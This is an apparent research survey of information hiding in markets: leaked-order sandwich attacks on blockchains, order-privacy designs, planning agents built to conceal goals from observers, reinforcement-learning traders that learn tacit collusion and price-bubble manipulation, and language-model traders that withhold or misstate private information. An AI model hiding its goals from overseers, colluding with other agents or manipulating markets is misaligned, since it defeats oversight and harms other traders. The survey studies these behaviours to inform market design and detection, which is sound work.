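Accidental leaks show how much more a secret is worth when few bots know it. Ethereum occasionally discards a block after its producer has published it, which exposes the private transactions inside before they execute. Of 56,730 private swaps exposed this way, 2,875 were later hit by sandwich attacks. The median attack earned one cent after fees when the swap had also reappeared in the public queue, and $37 when only bots watching discarded blocks could find it. These medians cover fewer than half of the attacks, because Heimbach and colleagues could not put a dollar value on the rest.

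#### Other blockchains

On Solana, which has no official public queue, Heimbach and colleagues counted 28 million attacks and estimated that the attackers kept $345 million after fees. For a time, widely used software let bots read some pending transactions up to a fifth of a second early. Its developer ended this in March 2024. The Solana Foundation and large investment pools then withdrew support from validators (the operators who produce Solana's blocks) that appeared to be helping attackers.

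While the early feed was open, the validators with unusually many attacks accounted for half of all attacks. By the final period, from October 2025, their share had fallen to 2%, but about 20,000 attacks a day continued. Bots now spread almost all of them over more than one block, and most victims use a few trading apps. Heimbach and colleagues could not establish whether the apps leak orders or just handle trades that are easier to attack.

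Tron, another blockchain, keeps its queue public but executes transactions in order of arrival, so bots cannot pay for a better position. Twelve bots still carried out 38,567 attacks, probably by spotting purchases early and getting their own orders to the block producer faster. Tron's rule seems to have replaced competition over fees with the kind of speed race that Budish, Cramton and Shim wanted to end.

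A bot on Base traded ahead of three accounts without a leak of their orders. Base has a single operator, which keeps its queue secret, but the accounts spent similar sums on different tokens about every two minutes, more than 230 times in all. The bot bought shortly before each expected purchase and sold shortly after it. It succeeded only about half the time and made about $200, but no private channel could have stopped it, because the accounts' trades were predictable, like those of Yang and Zhu's algorithm that sends 100 shares every second.

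Heimbach and colleagues found no attacks on Arbitrum or Monad, although the two chains have designs similar to those of Base and Solana. They warn that attack counts measure only what attackers do today, not what they could do. One of them works for Flashbots, which runs one of the auction services they studied.

### Encrypted orders, ordering rules and stated goals

A private channel still lets the block builder read every order. *SoK: Design Choices in Tendermint BFT Consensus* (2026) describes designs in which users encrypt their transactions and the network fixes their sequence before anyone decrypts them. This prevents bots from reading a pending purchase and placing trades around it. Many designs split the decryption key among a committee, whose members could still read orders early if enough of them colluded. Heimbach and colleagues point out that the app that prepares a transaction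 also sees it before encryption. Encryption delays the trades that correct price differences between pools.

In a commit-then-reveal auction, traders fix their orders before showing them. *SoK: Privacy-Preserving Order Matching* (2026) describes one called BlockAuction:

1. Each trader encrypts its order and publishes a digital fingerprint of the result, with a deposit. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the order, even which asset it concerns, but it exposes any later change.
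2. After bidding closes, traders publish their encrypted orders.
3. The operator decrypts the orders, matches them by a rule it has already announced, and publishes the keys to the matched orders so that traders can check the result.

A trader that does not reveal its order at the second step loses its deposit. Without this penalty, traders could commit to several orders and reveal only those that still looked profitable. Only the operator sees unmatched orders, which can show what their owners will try to buy next.

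A network can also leave orders readable but restrict how a builder arranges them. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (2026) summarises such rules by Ferreira and Parkes and calls their guarantees weak but provable. Under one rule, whenever the price is above its level at the start of the block, the next trade must be a sale if any sales are waiting. In the RATO attack, this would have forced the bot's sale to come straight after its purchase, before the trader bought anything, so the bot would have paid the pool's fees without making a profit. The bot could still hold its sale until the next block. Another trade might move the price first, but many bots already take that risk.

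Some services let users state a goal instead of a transaction, such as selling one ETH for at least a given number of dollars. Specialist firms, often called solvers, compete to carry it out. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives CoW Swap and 1inch Fusion as examples. The user has no transaction in the public queue for a bot to surround. But the solvers can see the user's goal and limit, much as the supplier agent in the earlier bargaining experiment knew the purchaser's price ceiling. Only competition between solvers stops them from giving the user just the minimum.

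AI agents may come to rely on such services because they can easily state a goal in ordinary language. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, found only one formal analysis of these systems, so it is hard to say when competition between solvers would fail.

### Who reads the order instead

As orders have moved out of public view on Ethereum, a few builders have come to dominate. In late 2022 no builder had more than 20% of the market. By September 2024 two of them, Titan and Beaverbuild, together had 87.7%. Zhang and colleagues report that the market was still highly concentrated in December 2025, after a newcomer, BuilderNet, had absorbed Beaverbuild's share. Among more than 164,000 streams of transactions, the researchers identified 75 that went mainly to particular builders. Those 75 brought in 71% of builders' trading-related revenue.

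A new builder needs such streams to win blocks, but has trouble attracting them until it wins blocks. The leaders later kept their market share even when their income from exclusive streams varied, so Zhang and colleagues blame the design of the builder market more than the streams. Better software may not be enough to challenge these firms. *AIDA* (2026) finds that more developers have started writing blockchain trading bots for trades that need only code and public data, and predicts that private orders, speed and capital will keep the profits concentrated even as AI makes the code cheaper.

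Builders could attack the private orders they receive, but Heimbach and colleagues found no builder whose blocks contained a suspicious share of the attacks. So far the concentration seems to have harmed competition between builders more than it has harmed the traders who trust them. Those traders still depend on the builders' good behaviour, and the $37 attacks suggest that exclusive knowledge can be tempting to exploit.

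Every rule described here for hiding orders still lets someone read them, whether the exchange, the dark pool's operator, the dealer, the builder or the app. This can help a trader if one reader with a reputation to protect replaces many hostile ones. But it gives the trader no reason to be more open, and it makes the remaining reader worth bribing or hacking.

Rules that make an order less useful to rivals do more to remove the motive to hide it. If every trade in a block took place at one price, a sandwich bot would buy and sell at the same price and gain nothing, no matter how many pending orders it could read. Sellers could still raise their prices if they saw the most a buyer would pay before the auction closed, which is a reason to keep bids sealed. The buyer would need secrecy only until the auction ended, not for the whole length of its plan.

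None of these rules protects a trader whose need lasts for weeks. The agent that must buy 200,000 GPU hours has as much to hide between auctions as it did before. The oil fund and the announced orders on Hyperliquid fared better because many traders competed to take the other side. That competition depends on who is in the market as well as on its rules.

A blockchain that hides pending orders usually still publishes completed trades. Heimbach and colleagues used this public record to count attacks on private transactions, and an owner can use it to check an agent's trades. But the bot on Base used the same record to predict its victims' next purchases. To let owners check their agents without helping rivals, a market would need to give owners a record that rivals cannot read.

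## Simulations: agents that plan or learn to hide their goals

An agent can choose actions that reveal more to its owner than to its rivals, even without a private record of its trades. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions to reach a goal, have built agents that do this without using language, after first working out how to hide a goal from a single observer. Economists have found that simple trading programs, which also don't use language, can learn to collude by trial and error in a simulated market.

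### Plans that fit several goals

In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) define a **k-ambiguous plan** as one that reaches the agent's true goal but leaves the observer with a record that fits at least k possible goals. The observer knows which goals are possible and how the agent can act, but some actions produce the same sensor readings.

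Take a robot that starts in the middle of a large open grid. A sensor records whether each move is horizontal or vertical, but not its direction. The observer knows that the robot is heading for one of three places:

- A, two squares east of the start;
- B, two squares west of it;
- C, four squares north of it.

The robot's goal is A. If it moves east twice, the observer records two horizontal moves, which could also have ended at B, so the shortest plan is 2-ambiguous. For a plan to be 3-ambiguous, its record must also fit a trip to C, which takes at least four vertical moves. The robot can go north, south, north and south before or after its two moves east. It then reaches A in six moves instead of two. The observer cannot rule out C, because a robot could have reached it by going north four times, east once and west once.

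Some decoys are impossible however many moves the robot makes. Suppose the observer also suspects D, one square east of the start. Each horizontal move switches the robot between even and odd columns. A trip to A therefore needs an even number of horizontal moves and a trip to D an odd number, so no plan that ends at A can leave D possible.

Ambiguity also depends on what the observer knows about the planner. Suppose a robot bound for C would not hide its goal and would go straight north. An observer who knew this could rule out C after seeing any horizontal move. The robot is safe only if it would leave the same record whichever goal it had. In this grid it can do so, using four extra moves for A or B and two for C. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the observer has no access to how the agent computes its plan. The traders in Kyle's market could not rely on that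 assumption, because everyone could work out everyone else's strategy.

In one of their examples, a robot arm had to put one block on top of another while a sensor detected the type of each action but not which block it involved. The ordinary plan took six actions, and a plan consistent with three possible goals took twelve. The arm finished its task in the first six and used the rest to move other blocks. In the worst case, the memory needed just to decide whether such a plan exists grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

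### Hiding what an agent is rewarded for

An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its reward function, the rule that assigns those rewards, defines its goal. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, built agents that make this function hard to guess. They call the agents deceptive, but mostly in the sense of hiding the truth, which is closer to concealment.

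Their observer starts with a list of possible reward functions. For each function, it adds up how far the agent's actions have fallen short of the best available actions. Every extra point of shortfall makes that function about 2.7 times less likely relative to the others.

The ambiguous agent uses this calculation to pick, from the actions that bring it closer to its real destination, the one that would leave the observer most uncertain. It drops a decoy destination once its path no longer makes sense for that decoy. Without this rule, it zigzagged between decoys and took longer. A second kind of agent, which Liu and colleagues call irrational, mixes in actions that make little sense for any destination.

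They tested the agents in mazes and in the video game Pacman. On average over the path, the observer rated an honest agent's real goal 24 percentage points more likely than the most likely decoy. The gap fell to 16 points for the ambiguous agent, and to 13 and 1 for two versions of the irrational one. The most irrational agent sometimes took a path more than four times as long as the honest agent's.

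Every agent's real goal became clearer as it took more actions. An agent walking to a single destination eventually runs out of paths that would also suit a decoy. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Masters and Sardina showing that, within a certain distance of its goal, an agent gains nothing by hiding its goal and should go straight there. The insider who must publish its trades similarly adds less noise each round and none in the last. An overseer who can wait will therefore probably learn the goal, but perhaps too late to stop the agent from reaching it.

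Liu and colleagues also showed partial paths to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After seeing a quarter of the path, the participants made guesses that were close to random. Early on, they tended to rate a decoy as more likely than the honest agent's real destination, perhaps because they expected a trick. If that is the reason, an honest agent can lose credibility when observers know that other agents hide their goals.

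### Randomising against a defender

Unlike Liu and colleagues' observer, which only watches, the defender in *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) acts on its guess. An attacker crosses a grid towards a target that both sides know. After watching the attacker's first six moves, the defender puts up one of two barriers. The attacker loses 0.1 points for each step and gains 1 point for reaching the target.

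The attacker keeps secret which map it has. "Start-mappers" have a map that is detailed near the start and coarse near the target, and "target-mappers" have the reverse. Where the map is coarse, the attacker must follow the same rule in every square of a large block, so it may have to move at random to get past an obstacle. Barrier 1 is worse for start-mappers, and barrier 2 is worse for target-mappers.

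At one junction, a target-mapper always goes up. A start-mapper would go right if the defender already knew its type, but here it copies the target-mapper 35.8% of the time. If the two types are equally common, a defender who sees the attacker go up should put the chance of a start-mapper at

0.358 / (0.358 + 1) ≈ 26.4%

The attacker's expected scores from that point on, rounded, are:

| Attacker that went up | Barrier 1 | Barrier 2 |
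|---|---|---|
| Start-mapper | −0.80 | 0.09 |
| Target-mapper | 0.10 | −0.23 |

With a 26.4% chance of a start-mapper, both barriers give the same average, −0.141, so the defender cannot do better than choose at random. In Guan and colleagues' solution, it picks each barrier half the time. The attacker's average score over the whole game is −0.841, compared with −0.978 if the defender knew the attacker's type from the beginning.

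This solution assumes that the attacker commits to its probabilities in advance and that the defender knows them. Without that commitment, a start-mapper would be tempted to go up every time. Against a defender who chose each barrier with equal probability, going up would earn it about −0.35, compared with −0.67 for going right. With the same payoffs, the defender could remove this temptation by choosing barrier 1 about 85% of the time after seeing the attacker go up.

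How much the attacker randomises depends on what the defender already believes. If 80% of attackers are start-mappers, a start-mapper goes up only 9% of the time, so a defender who sees the attacker go up again puts the chance of a start-mapper at about 26%. If only 20% are start-mappers, both types always go up, which hides the start-mapper perfectly without any randomness, and the defender chooses barrier 2. Guan and colleagues call this purposeful concealment, because the attacker hides only when doing so improves its score. An agent built to maximise the observer's uncertainty would sometimes lower its score to create confusion that didn't benefit it.

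### Clear to a friend, ambiguous to an enemy

An agent in a market usually wants its owner, but not its rivals, to understand its goals. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) studies this problem using an agent whose friend and enemy watch the same actions through different sensors. The agent looks for a plan that leaves the enemy with many possible explanations of its goal and the friend with few.

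Suppose the enemy in the grid example has a sensor that detects only whether a move is horizontal or vertical. The friend's sensor can tell north and east from south and west, but cannot tell north from east or south from west. Both sensors come from Kulkarni and colleagues' grid tests.

The friend can keep a running total, adding one for each move north or east and subtracting one for each move south or west. The six-move plan to A gives a total of 2, while a trip to B would give −2 and a trip to C would give 4. So the friend knows the goal is A, but the enemy still cannot rule out any of the three.

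Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by its goal difference:

(goals left for the enemy − goals left for the friend) / (number of possible goals − 1)

The six-move plan scores (3 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1, the maximum. The two-move plan also lets the friend work out that the goal is A, but it lets the enemy narrow the goal to A or B, so it scores ½. The four extra moves serve only to confuse the enemy.

Their own example is a truck that must deliver two packages, with two available at each of two factories. The friend can tell from barcodes which factory a package came from, but not which of that factory's packages it is. The enemy can't tell any of the packages apart. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend can only narrow the load down to four possible pairs. If it takes both from the same factory, the friend knows exactly which packages it has, while the enemy still can't rule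 out any of the six possible pairs. The truck can do this only because it is free to choose what to deliver. If a client needed one package from each factory, the friend would know less.

#### What the agent must know, and when it cannot succeed

The agent needs to know how each observer's sensor groups actions and what each observer believed at the start. Both observers know the possible goals and how the agent can act. If all the goals are equally likely and the observers reason perfectly, a plan that leaves the enemy with at least k possible goals and the friend with at most j gives the enemy at most a 1/k chance of identifying the true goal and the friend at least a 1/j chance.

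If the two sensors are identical, every plan leaves friend and enemy equally informed, so the agent cannot favor its friend. It also cannot do so deliberately if it does not know what the sensors detect. Even different sensors may not be enough. Suppose another possible goal lies two squares north of the start. A trip there also gives the friend a total of 2, so no plan for A lets the friend distinguish between those two goals, and the robot would have to inform its friend in some other way.

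Kulkarni and colleagues tried two ways of finding plans in six simulated worlds, including one with boxes to push and one with cans to recycle. An exact method found the best plan for a given number of steps, but could not run on the three most complex worlds. A faster search could run on them. It aimed to leave at least three of five goals possible for the enemy and at most three for the friend. Its average scores were 0.26, 0.24 and 0.36, so the enemy ended up with only about one more possible goal than the friend. Planning for only one audience did worse, and sometimes left the enemy better informed than the friend.

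An owner might object that the score can favor a plan that leaves the friend unsure of the agent's goal. A plan that leaves the friend with two possible goals and the enemy with five scores higher than a plan that leaves the friend with one and the enemy with three, although the friend can identify the goal only under the second plan. Kulkarni and colleagues' method also accepts fixed limits, and an owner who must be able to check the agent should insist on j = 1, so that the friend is left with only one possible goal.

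The approach is weakest where the agent has to guess what its rivals can see. In the grid, a rival that had both its own record and the friend's would know every move exactly, since a move listed as horizontal in one and "north or east" in the other must be east. The agent would not notice that its plan had stopped working. The two leaky order feeds on Ethereum posed the same danger.

The method also works against any observer the designer labels an enemy. In their 2018 paper, Kulkarni and colleagues programmed a kitchen robot to keep a recipe secret from the person beside it. It distracted the person by asking them to stir, then took sugar from an unlabelled container. In another version, it asked for the labelled sugar so that the person would know what it was adding. Similarly, the friend could be another agent in a cartel instead of the owner, and the agents could agree on their signals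 beforehand. A rule requiring confidential reports would make the overseer the friend.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Most of these planning agents hide their goals because their designers built them to, and Guan and colleagues calculated the best way for their attacker to do so. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) instead let their agents find their own strategies. They put several informed traders into a repeated version of Kyle's market, where each learned by trial and error how much to trade on its information.

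Theory predicts that traders who share the same information will rush to use it. Suppose two GPU agents both know that an hour now priced at $2.00 is worth $2.04, and that price impact stays at 2 cents per 10,000 hours. They would earn more if both held back, but each can gain by cheating on the other:

| | Hours bought by each | Expected price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5,000 and 5,000 | $2.020 | $100 and $100 |
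| First one cheats | 7,500 and 5,000 | $2.025 | $112.50 and $75 |
| Both compete | 6,667 and 6,667 | $2.027 | $89 and $89 |

A price trigger can deter cheating. The agents hold back as long as the price stays near the level they expect, and compete hard for a while if it moves too far away. Cheating then earns an extra $12.50 today but lowers later profits. This works only if the agents can detect cheating, which here raises the price by half a cent. That is hard to detect when noise traders typically buy or sell 10,000 hours, which moves the price by 2 cents, but easy when they typically trade 1,000 hours and move it by only 0.2 cents.

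In Kyle's original market, less noise would not help the agents, because price impact would rise and they would cut their orders in proportion. The extra order from cheating would still typically be only a quarter the size of the noise. Dou and colleagues prove that price triggers cannot sustain collusion when prices are this efficient or when noise is high. They therefore add investors who respond to price but not to news about value, and a market maker who wants to avoid holding too much of the asset. These changes make prices less efficient, so price impact can stay low even when there is little noise.

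#### Learning by trial and error

Each trader in the simulation used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. The situation here consisted only of the asset's value and the last price. After each round, the trader updated one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + ρ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α, the forgetting rate, is the weight on the latest experience, and ρ is the weight on future profit. The trader usually took the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tried one at random, less often as training went on.

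When noise was low and prices were inefficient, the traders learned something close to a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously until an unexpected price set off a period of aggressive trading that lowered everyone's profits. They had no way to communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

With a lot of noise or efficient prices, the traders did not learn triggers, but they still earned more than competing traders would. Dou and colleagues trace this to a learning bias. Suppose a trader's table lists an estimated profit of $90 for a bold order and $80 for a cautious one, the forgetting rate α is 0.1, and future profits don't matter. If the bold order happens to lose $100, its estimate drops to $71. The trader switches to the cautious order and hardly ever tries the bold one again, so it doesn't discover that the loss was bad luck. If the bold order happens to make $280 instead,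 its estimate rises to $109. The trader keeps using it until the estimate settles back down, and remains exposed to the next unlucky loss. Bold orders have more variable profits, so traders tend to abandon them. Traders with a higher forgetting rate overreact more to a single loss, and collusive profits in the simulations rose with that rate.

| | Price triggers | Biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little noise and inefficient prices | Much noise or efficient prices |
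| More noise | Weakens collusion | Strengthens it |
| More weight on future profit | Strengthens collusion | Has little effect |
| Who mainly pays | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |

In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank, Goldstein (2026) adds that profits were above the competitive level when noise was low or high, "but not in the middle". Moderate noise therefore seems to protect competition by hiding cheating from traders who might otherwise collude, while under too much noise each trader learns to be timid.

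Traders who hold back reveal less of what they know, so both kinds of collusion make prices less informative. Neither is quite concealment, because the biased learners would trade the same way if nobody could see them, and the traders with price triggers need to be able to infer what the others are doing.

Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets better than results from experiments on people, because an algorithm does not know it is in a laboratory. But in the main experiments, every trader used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion, though they do not think it essential. Real trading firms may use quite different methods, and their markets change while their programs are still learning. Dou and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept.

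A firm could break the second kind of collusion by using a better algorithm. In an earlier draft, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) let the traders learn both how to trade and how sophisticated their algorithms should be. The traders often settled on simple algorithms, even though any one of them could have earned more by upgrading alone. One trader's upgrade tends to push the others to upgrade too, which leaves them all with little profit.

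### When visibility helps a cartel

Dou and colleagues describe a paradox in the same draft. When prices closely reflect informed traders' orders, each trader can work out what the others did. That makes a price trigger more effective, so the traders hold back more, and prices reflect less of what they know. They conclude that a market dominated by such traders can never have perfectly informative prices.

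This complicates the case for making agents' orders more visible. Publishing orders can reduce suspicion, attract traders to the other side and limit an insider's profits. But in a market with a few agents that trade with each other every day, it can also show each of them which one cheated on the cartel. In the GPU example, a public list of orders would immediately reveal the cheating agent's extra 2,500 hours, however much noise trading there was. The cheating agent might disguise its extra orders as random variation, as the insider in Huddart and colleagues' model disguises its information, so a cartel would probably also want its members to trade predictably.

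Visibility can also be useful in such a market, because it would help traders enforce the restraint that protects forced sellers in Carlin and colleagues' model. The danger is greatest when a few agents have similar information, meet often and can see each other's individual orders soon after they place them. Publishing only totals, or individual orders after a long delay, should make a price trigger harder to enforce, though Dou and colleagues did not test either rule.

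Goldstein notes that regulators usually look for communication or intent as proof of collusion, but these traders exchanged no messages and had no instruction to collude. An overseer who could read their tables might find a price trigger. The tables would then show high estimates for cautious orders after normal prices and for bold orders after surprising ones. Biased learning would be harder to spot because the tables would show only low estimates for bold orders, and the overseer would have to test those orders again to learn that the estimates were wrong. A market-wide record of trades would show neither the estimates nor what each trader knew about the asset's value. Researchers have since tested whether language-model traders also enforce a cartel.

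### Speculators that plan ahead

Basic Q-learning only reacts to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up in which traders can also anticipate how today's orders will affect tomorrow's market. The market now includes feedback traders, who buy when the price has risen and sell when it has fallen, and arbitrageurs, who bet against wrong prices but have limited capital.

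When good news arrives, the planning traders buy together until the price is higher than the news justifies. Feedback traders buy as the price rises, and the planners sell to them before it returns to the asset's true value. After bad news, the planners can do the reverse. Goldstein reports that traders using basic Q-learning did not behave this way.

This kind of cooperation is harder to sustain than holding back. Once the price is far too high, each planner has an incentive to sell before the others. But if the price never rises far, the group has little profit to withhold from a planner that cheats. Dou finds that the planners overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating. They settled on creating bubbles when feedback trading was strong.

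The planners' later purchases are closer to deception than holding back is. They push up a price that the planners know is too high but that others may take as evidence of value. A regulator watching their orders would first see informed traders buying on good news, which is normal and useful. The purchases become manipulative only once the price passes the true value, and a regulator who does not know that value cannot tell when this happens. The later sales would be suspicious, but honest traders also sell when they think a price has risen too far. To tell manipulators from honest traders, the regulator would need to know what the agents thought the asset was worth when they bought it.

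## Experiments with language-model agents in markets

The trading programs in the last section began with no knowledge and learned from their profits and losses. A language-model agent brings habits from its training and follows a prompt, so it can hide its intentions for three reasons. **Instructed hiding** happens because the prompt asks for it or allows it. **Habitual hiding** happens whether or not anyone could profit from what the agent reveals. **Responsive hiding** increases when rivals exploit what they learn and decreases when they can't.

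Finance theory predicts only hiding that responds to incentives, and the difference between this and habitual hiding matters to market designers. If all orders execute at one price, rivals gain less from reading them, so an agent that responds to incentives should become more open. An agent that hides out of habit would keep hiding, and its developer would have to retrain it.

### Three traders with private signals

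In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether language-model agents can work out each other's private information from prices. Three agents traded "Yes" shares, which paid £1 if a company's profits passed a target and nothing otherwise, and "No" shares, which did the reverse. Whether profits passed the target depended on whether sales had passed a million in each of three countries. This was 50% likely for each country, and each agent knew the result for only some of them. The agents started with £1,000 each and took turns to trade over three, six or nine rounds. A formula adjusted the price after every trade. In half the markets, the agents could also post public comments.

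Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, including versions of Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and GPT-5 mini. Another 576 markets in April used three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns show how often the final price came within 10 pence of the correct value.

| Difficulty | Each agent knows | Answer is Yes if | Facts in the experiment | January | April |
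|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are true | All true | 69% | 81% |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | A and B true, C false | 69% | 100% |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | All true | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | The other two agents' facts | Exactly two are true | All true | 19% | 17% |

The very hard version is difficult because agents have to learn from a price that does not move. The first agent knows whether B and C are true, and the others can infer from its price of 50 pence that B and C are not both false. The second agent knows whether A and C are true. If C were false, it could infer that B was true and know the answer for certain, so when it leaves the price at 50 pence, it reveals that C is true. The third agent knows that A and B are true, so it can work out that all three are true and the answer is No.

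The agents rarely managed this. Two-thirds of the April markets at this level ended close to 50 pence. The stronger models were confidently wrong in 10% of markets, compared with 30% for the January models, but they found the answer no more often. Galanis compares this with experiments on people, most of whom also manage no more than about two steps of reasoning about what others know. An agent would not need to hide very carefully from rivals like these.

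Some results suggest that agents exploited one another. In the first wave, agents made more money if they scored higher on an index of general ability, and less if the others in their market scored higher. The third agent to trade, which had seen two orders before its first turn, made about £20 on average, while the first lost £58 and the second lost £100. Theory also predicts that the third agent will do best, but that all three will make a profit. Galanis also cites an experiment by Saxena and others in which advanced models adapted to less sophisticated traders and exploited them.

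#### An order that says more than the comment

Galanis reproduces part of the record of one market. The first agent knew that one fact was true, and the answer would be Yes if one more was true. It correctly put the chance of Yes at 75%. The price was 50 pence, so it should have bought about 110 shares, which would have raised the price to 75 pence and given it an expected profit of £13.

The first agent instead bought 534 shares, which pushed the price above 99 pence. It paid about £465 for shares that, by its own estimate, were worth £400. In its private note, it wrongly described the new price as "still below my true belief". In public it said only that its analysis pointed to a higher probability. This comment concealed the private fact, but everyone could infer from the order that the agent was very confident, which it had no reason to be. The second agent then spent £499.52 on shares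 that could pay at most £500.

This is only one market, but it shows why how well agents conceal their intentions should be measured separately for messages and orders. An agent that writes guarded messages may still reveal its intentions to any rival through its trades.

### What the agents held back

Each time an agent traded in a market with comments, the prompt asked it for a public reason and a private one, which only the same agent would see on its next turn. Galanis compared the two in three ways:

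- cosine similarity, which measures how many words the two messages share, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- the word gap, which is the length of the private message minus that of the public one;
- a judgement by another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, of whether the public message revealed the agent's private information, withheld it or stated the opposite.

Private messages averaged 83.5 words and public ones 40, and private messages were longer on average in 99% of markets. Galanis describes this as hoarding information, which seems too strong because the private message also served as the agent's memory. An agent with nothing to hide would still have had good reason to put its calculations there. This could also explain the low similarity between private and public messages.

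The judge's verdicts are better evidence because they concern the private information itself. Their weakness is that the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the traders. The statistical model also puts revealing, withholding and lying on a single scale, so its estimates do not separate withholding from lying.

#### Openness in rounds 3, 6 and 9

Agents were most likely to withhold information or lie in round 1. The odds of their doing so were 39% to 49% lower in rounds 3, 6 and 9 than in round 1, but only 8% to 19% lower in rounds 4, 5, 7 and 8. Since markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, this pattern could look like a deliberate plan to keep a secret until the end, when it no longer has any value.

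Galanis shows that it was not. After an agent's last turn, nothing it revealed could reduce its profit. In a nine-round market, the first agent's last turn was round 7 and the second's was round 8, yet neither became clearly more open then. The third agent became more open in round 6, although it still had to trade in round 9.

The behaviour in round 6 of the nine-round market is the stronger evidence, because the third agent could have lost money by revealing its information then. An agent on its last turn neither gains nor loses by revealing its information, so in theory it has no reason to prefer revealing or concealing it.

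Galanis suggests that the agents treated rounds numbered in multiples of three as possible endings. But it was always the third agent's turn in those rounds, so the behavior could also be due to its place in the trading order. According to the prompt, trading starts again after the "last participant" has traded, which may have made each of the third agent's turns look like an ending.

#### Habit or strategy?

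Another comparison suggests that most of this hiding was habitual. Galanis told some agents to maximise their profit over all rounds and others to consider only the current round. An agent that ignores future rounds has no reason to protect its information, but the judge found nearly the same amount of hiding in both groups.

Market length made no difference either. In three-round markets each agent traded once, so it had no later trade to protect, while in nine-round markets each agent traded three times. After allowing for the round, the odds of withholding or lying differed by less than 4% between markets of different lengths, well within the margin of error.

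Agents became more guarded in a second wave of 1,728 markets, in which Galanis gave them a summary of the first wave's results and every agent's score for general ability. The word gap grew by about 15 words, and the odds of withholding or lying rose to 2.4 times their previous level. The agents may have been responding to what they learned about their rivals. But the summary appeared under a heading containing the words "Strategic Context", and it said that public comments did not make markets more accurate. Either could have made the agents more secretive even if no rival had exploited them. Because the second wave combined several changes and ran after the first had finished, it cannot show which change mattered.

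### Making use of cover

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) put language-model agents in Kyle's market, where noise traders' orders give cover to informed traders. The informed traders all learned a new asset value at the start of each period, so they had no information to protect from one period to the next. The experiment can therefore show whether agents adjust to the amount of cover, but not whether they conceal information over time as Kyle's patient insider does.

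A lone informed trader should double its orders when noise doubles. Tran and Yu measured how much each model ordered per unit of value at two levels of noise.

| Lone trader | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best strategy | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no reasoning | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, with reasoning | 0.48 | 1.88 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 0.50 | 2.00 |

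Models that answered immediately hardly adjusted, while those that first reasoned step by step came close to the best strategy. GPT-5.5 matched it without being told how the market set prices. It could have done this without thinking about concealment, by noticing in its trading history that its orders moved the price less when there was more noise.

#### Competing or holding back

With two informed traders and a noise level of 1, each orders 0.71 per unit of value if they compete and 0.53 if they form a cartel that maximises their joint profit. These figures come from a short calculation. If the traders order β₁ and β₂ per unit of value and price impact is λ, the first trader's average profit is proportional to

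β₁ × (1 − λ(β₁ + β₂))

When each trader does the best it can given the other's order, both order 1/(3λ). If they maximise their combined profit, each orders 1/(4λ). Tran and Yu set λ at about 0.47, so these orders are 0.71 and 0.53. The traders earn one-eighth more as a cartel than when they compete. The two GPU agents in the previous section faced the same choice, between 6,667 and 5,000 hours.

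Orders near 0.53 do not prove that a cartel exists, because traders can also hold back without any threat of punishment, as Dou and colleagues' biased learners did.

### Forcing one trader to cheat

Tran and Yu looked for punishment by copying a running market, including each agent's history and notes and the upcoming random numbers. In one copy, they made a trader order more aggressively for a single period. They then let both copies continue and measured the difference in the other trader's behavior. Because the copies were otherwise identical, any consistent difference must have come from the forced order.

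They checked this by running pairs of copies without a forced order. Copies of models run on their own computers made the same choice 94% to 98% of the time. Copies of models accessed through OpenAI's service did so only 23% to 45% of the time, which made those results less precise but did not bias them.

The test also needed to detect punishment by traders known to punish. When the prompt told agents to punish cheating and showed them each other's orders, Qwen3-8B raised its orders by 0.34 per unit of value after a forced deviation, and GPT-5.4-nano by 0.58. When Qwen3-8B could see only the total order flow, it mostly punished random noise, and its response to real cheating was too small to distinguish from zero. This supports Dou and colleagues' conclusion that noise makes a cartel hard to police.

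Agents that were not instructed to punish did not. Two of 140 tests showed a significant response, about as many as chance would produce. The 24 most informative tests, in which agents could see each other's orders, showed none. However, most of these agents earned no more than competing traders would, so they had no collusive profits to protect.

#### A rule that looks like a cartel

Tran and Yu also trained small models by reinforcement learning. In self-play, where every trader was a copy of the model in training, Qwen3-0.6B learned to place orders exactly equal to the asset's value. It did this with or without a rival, and even when training gave it no credit for future profits.

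| Noise | Competitive order | Cartel order | Trained model's order | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 1.00 | Very aggressive competition |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1.00 | A cartel |

At the higher noise level, the traders earned as much as a cartel would, but neither reacted when the other cheated. An overseer who looked only at profits would have suspected collusion, although the traders were just following a fixed rule.

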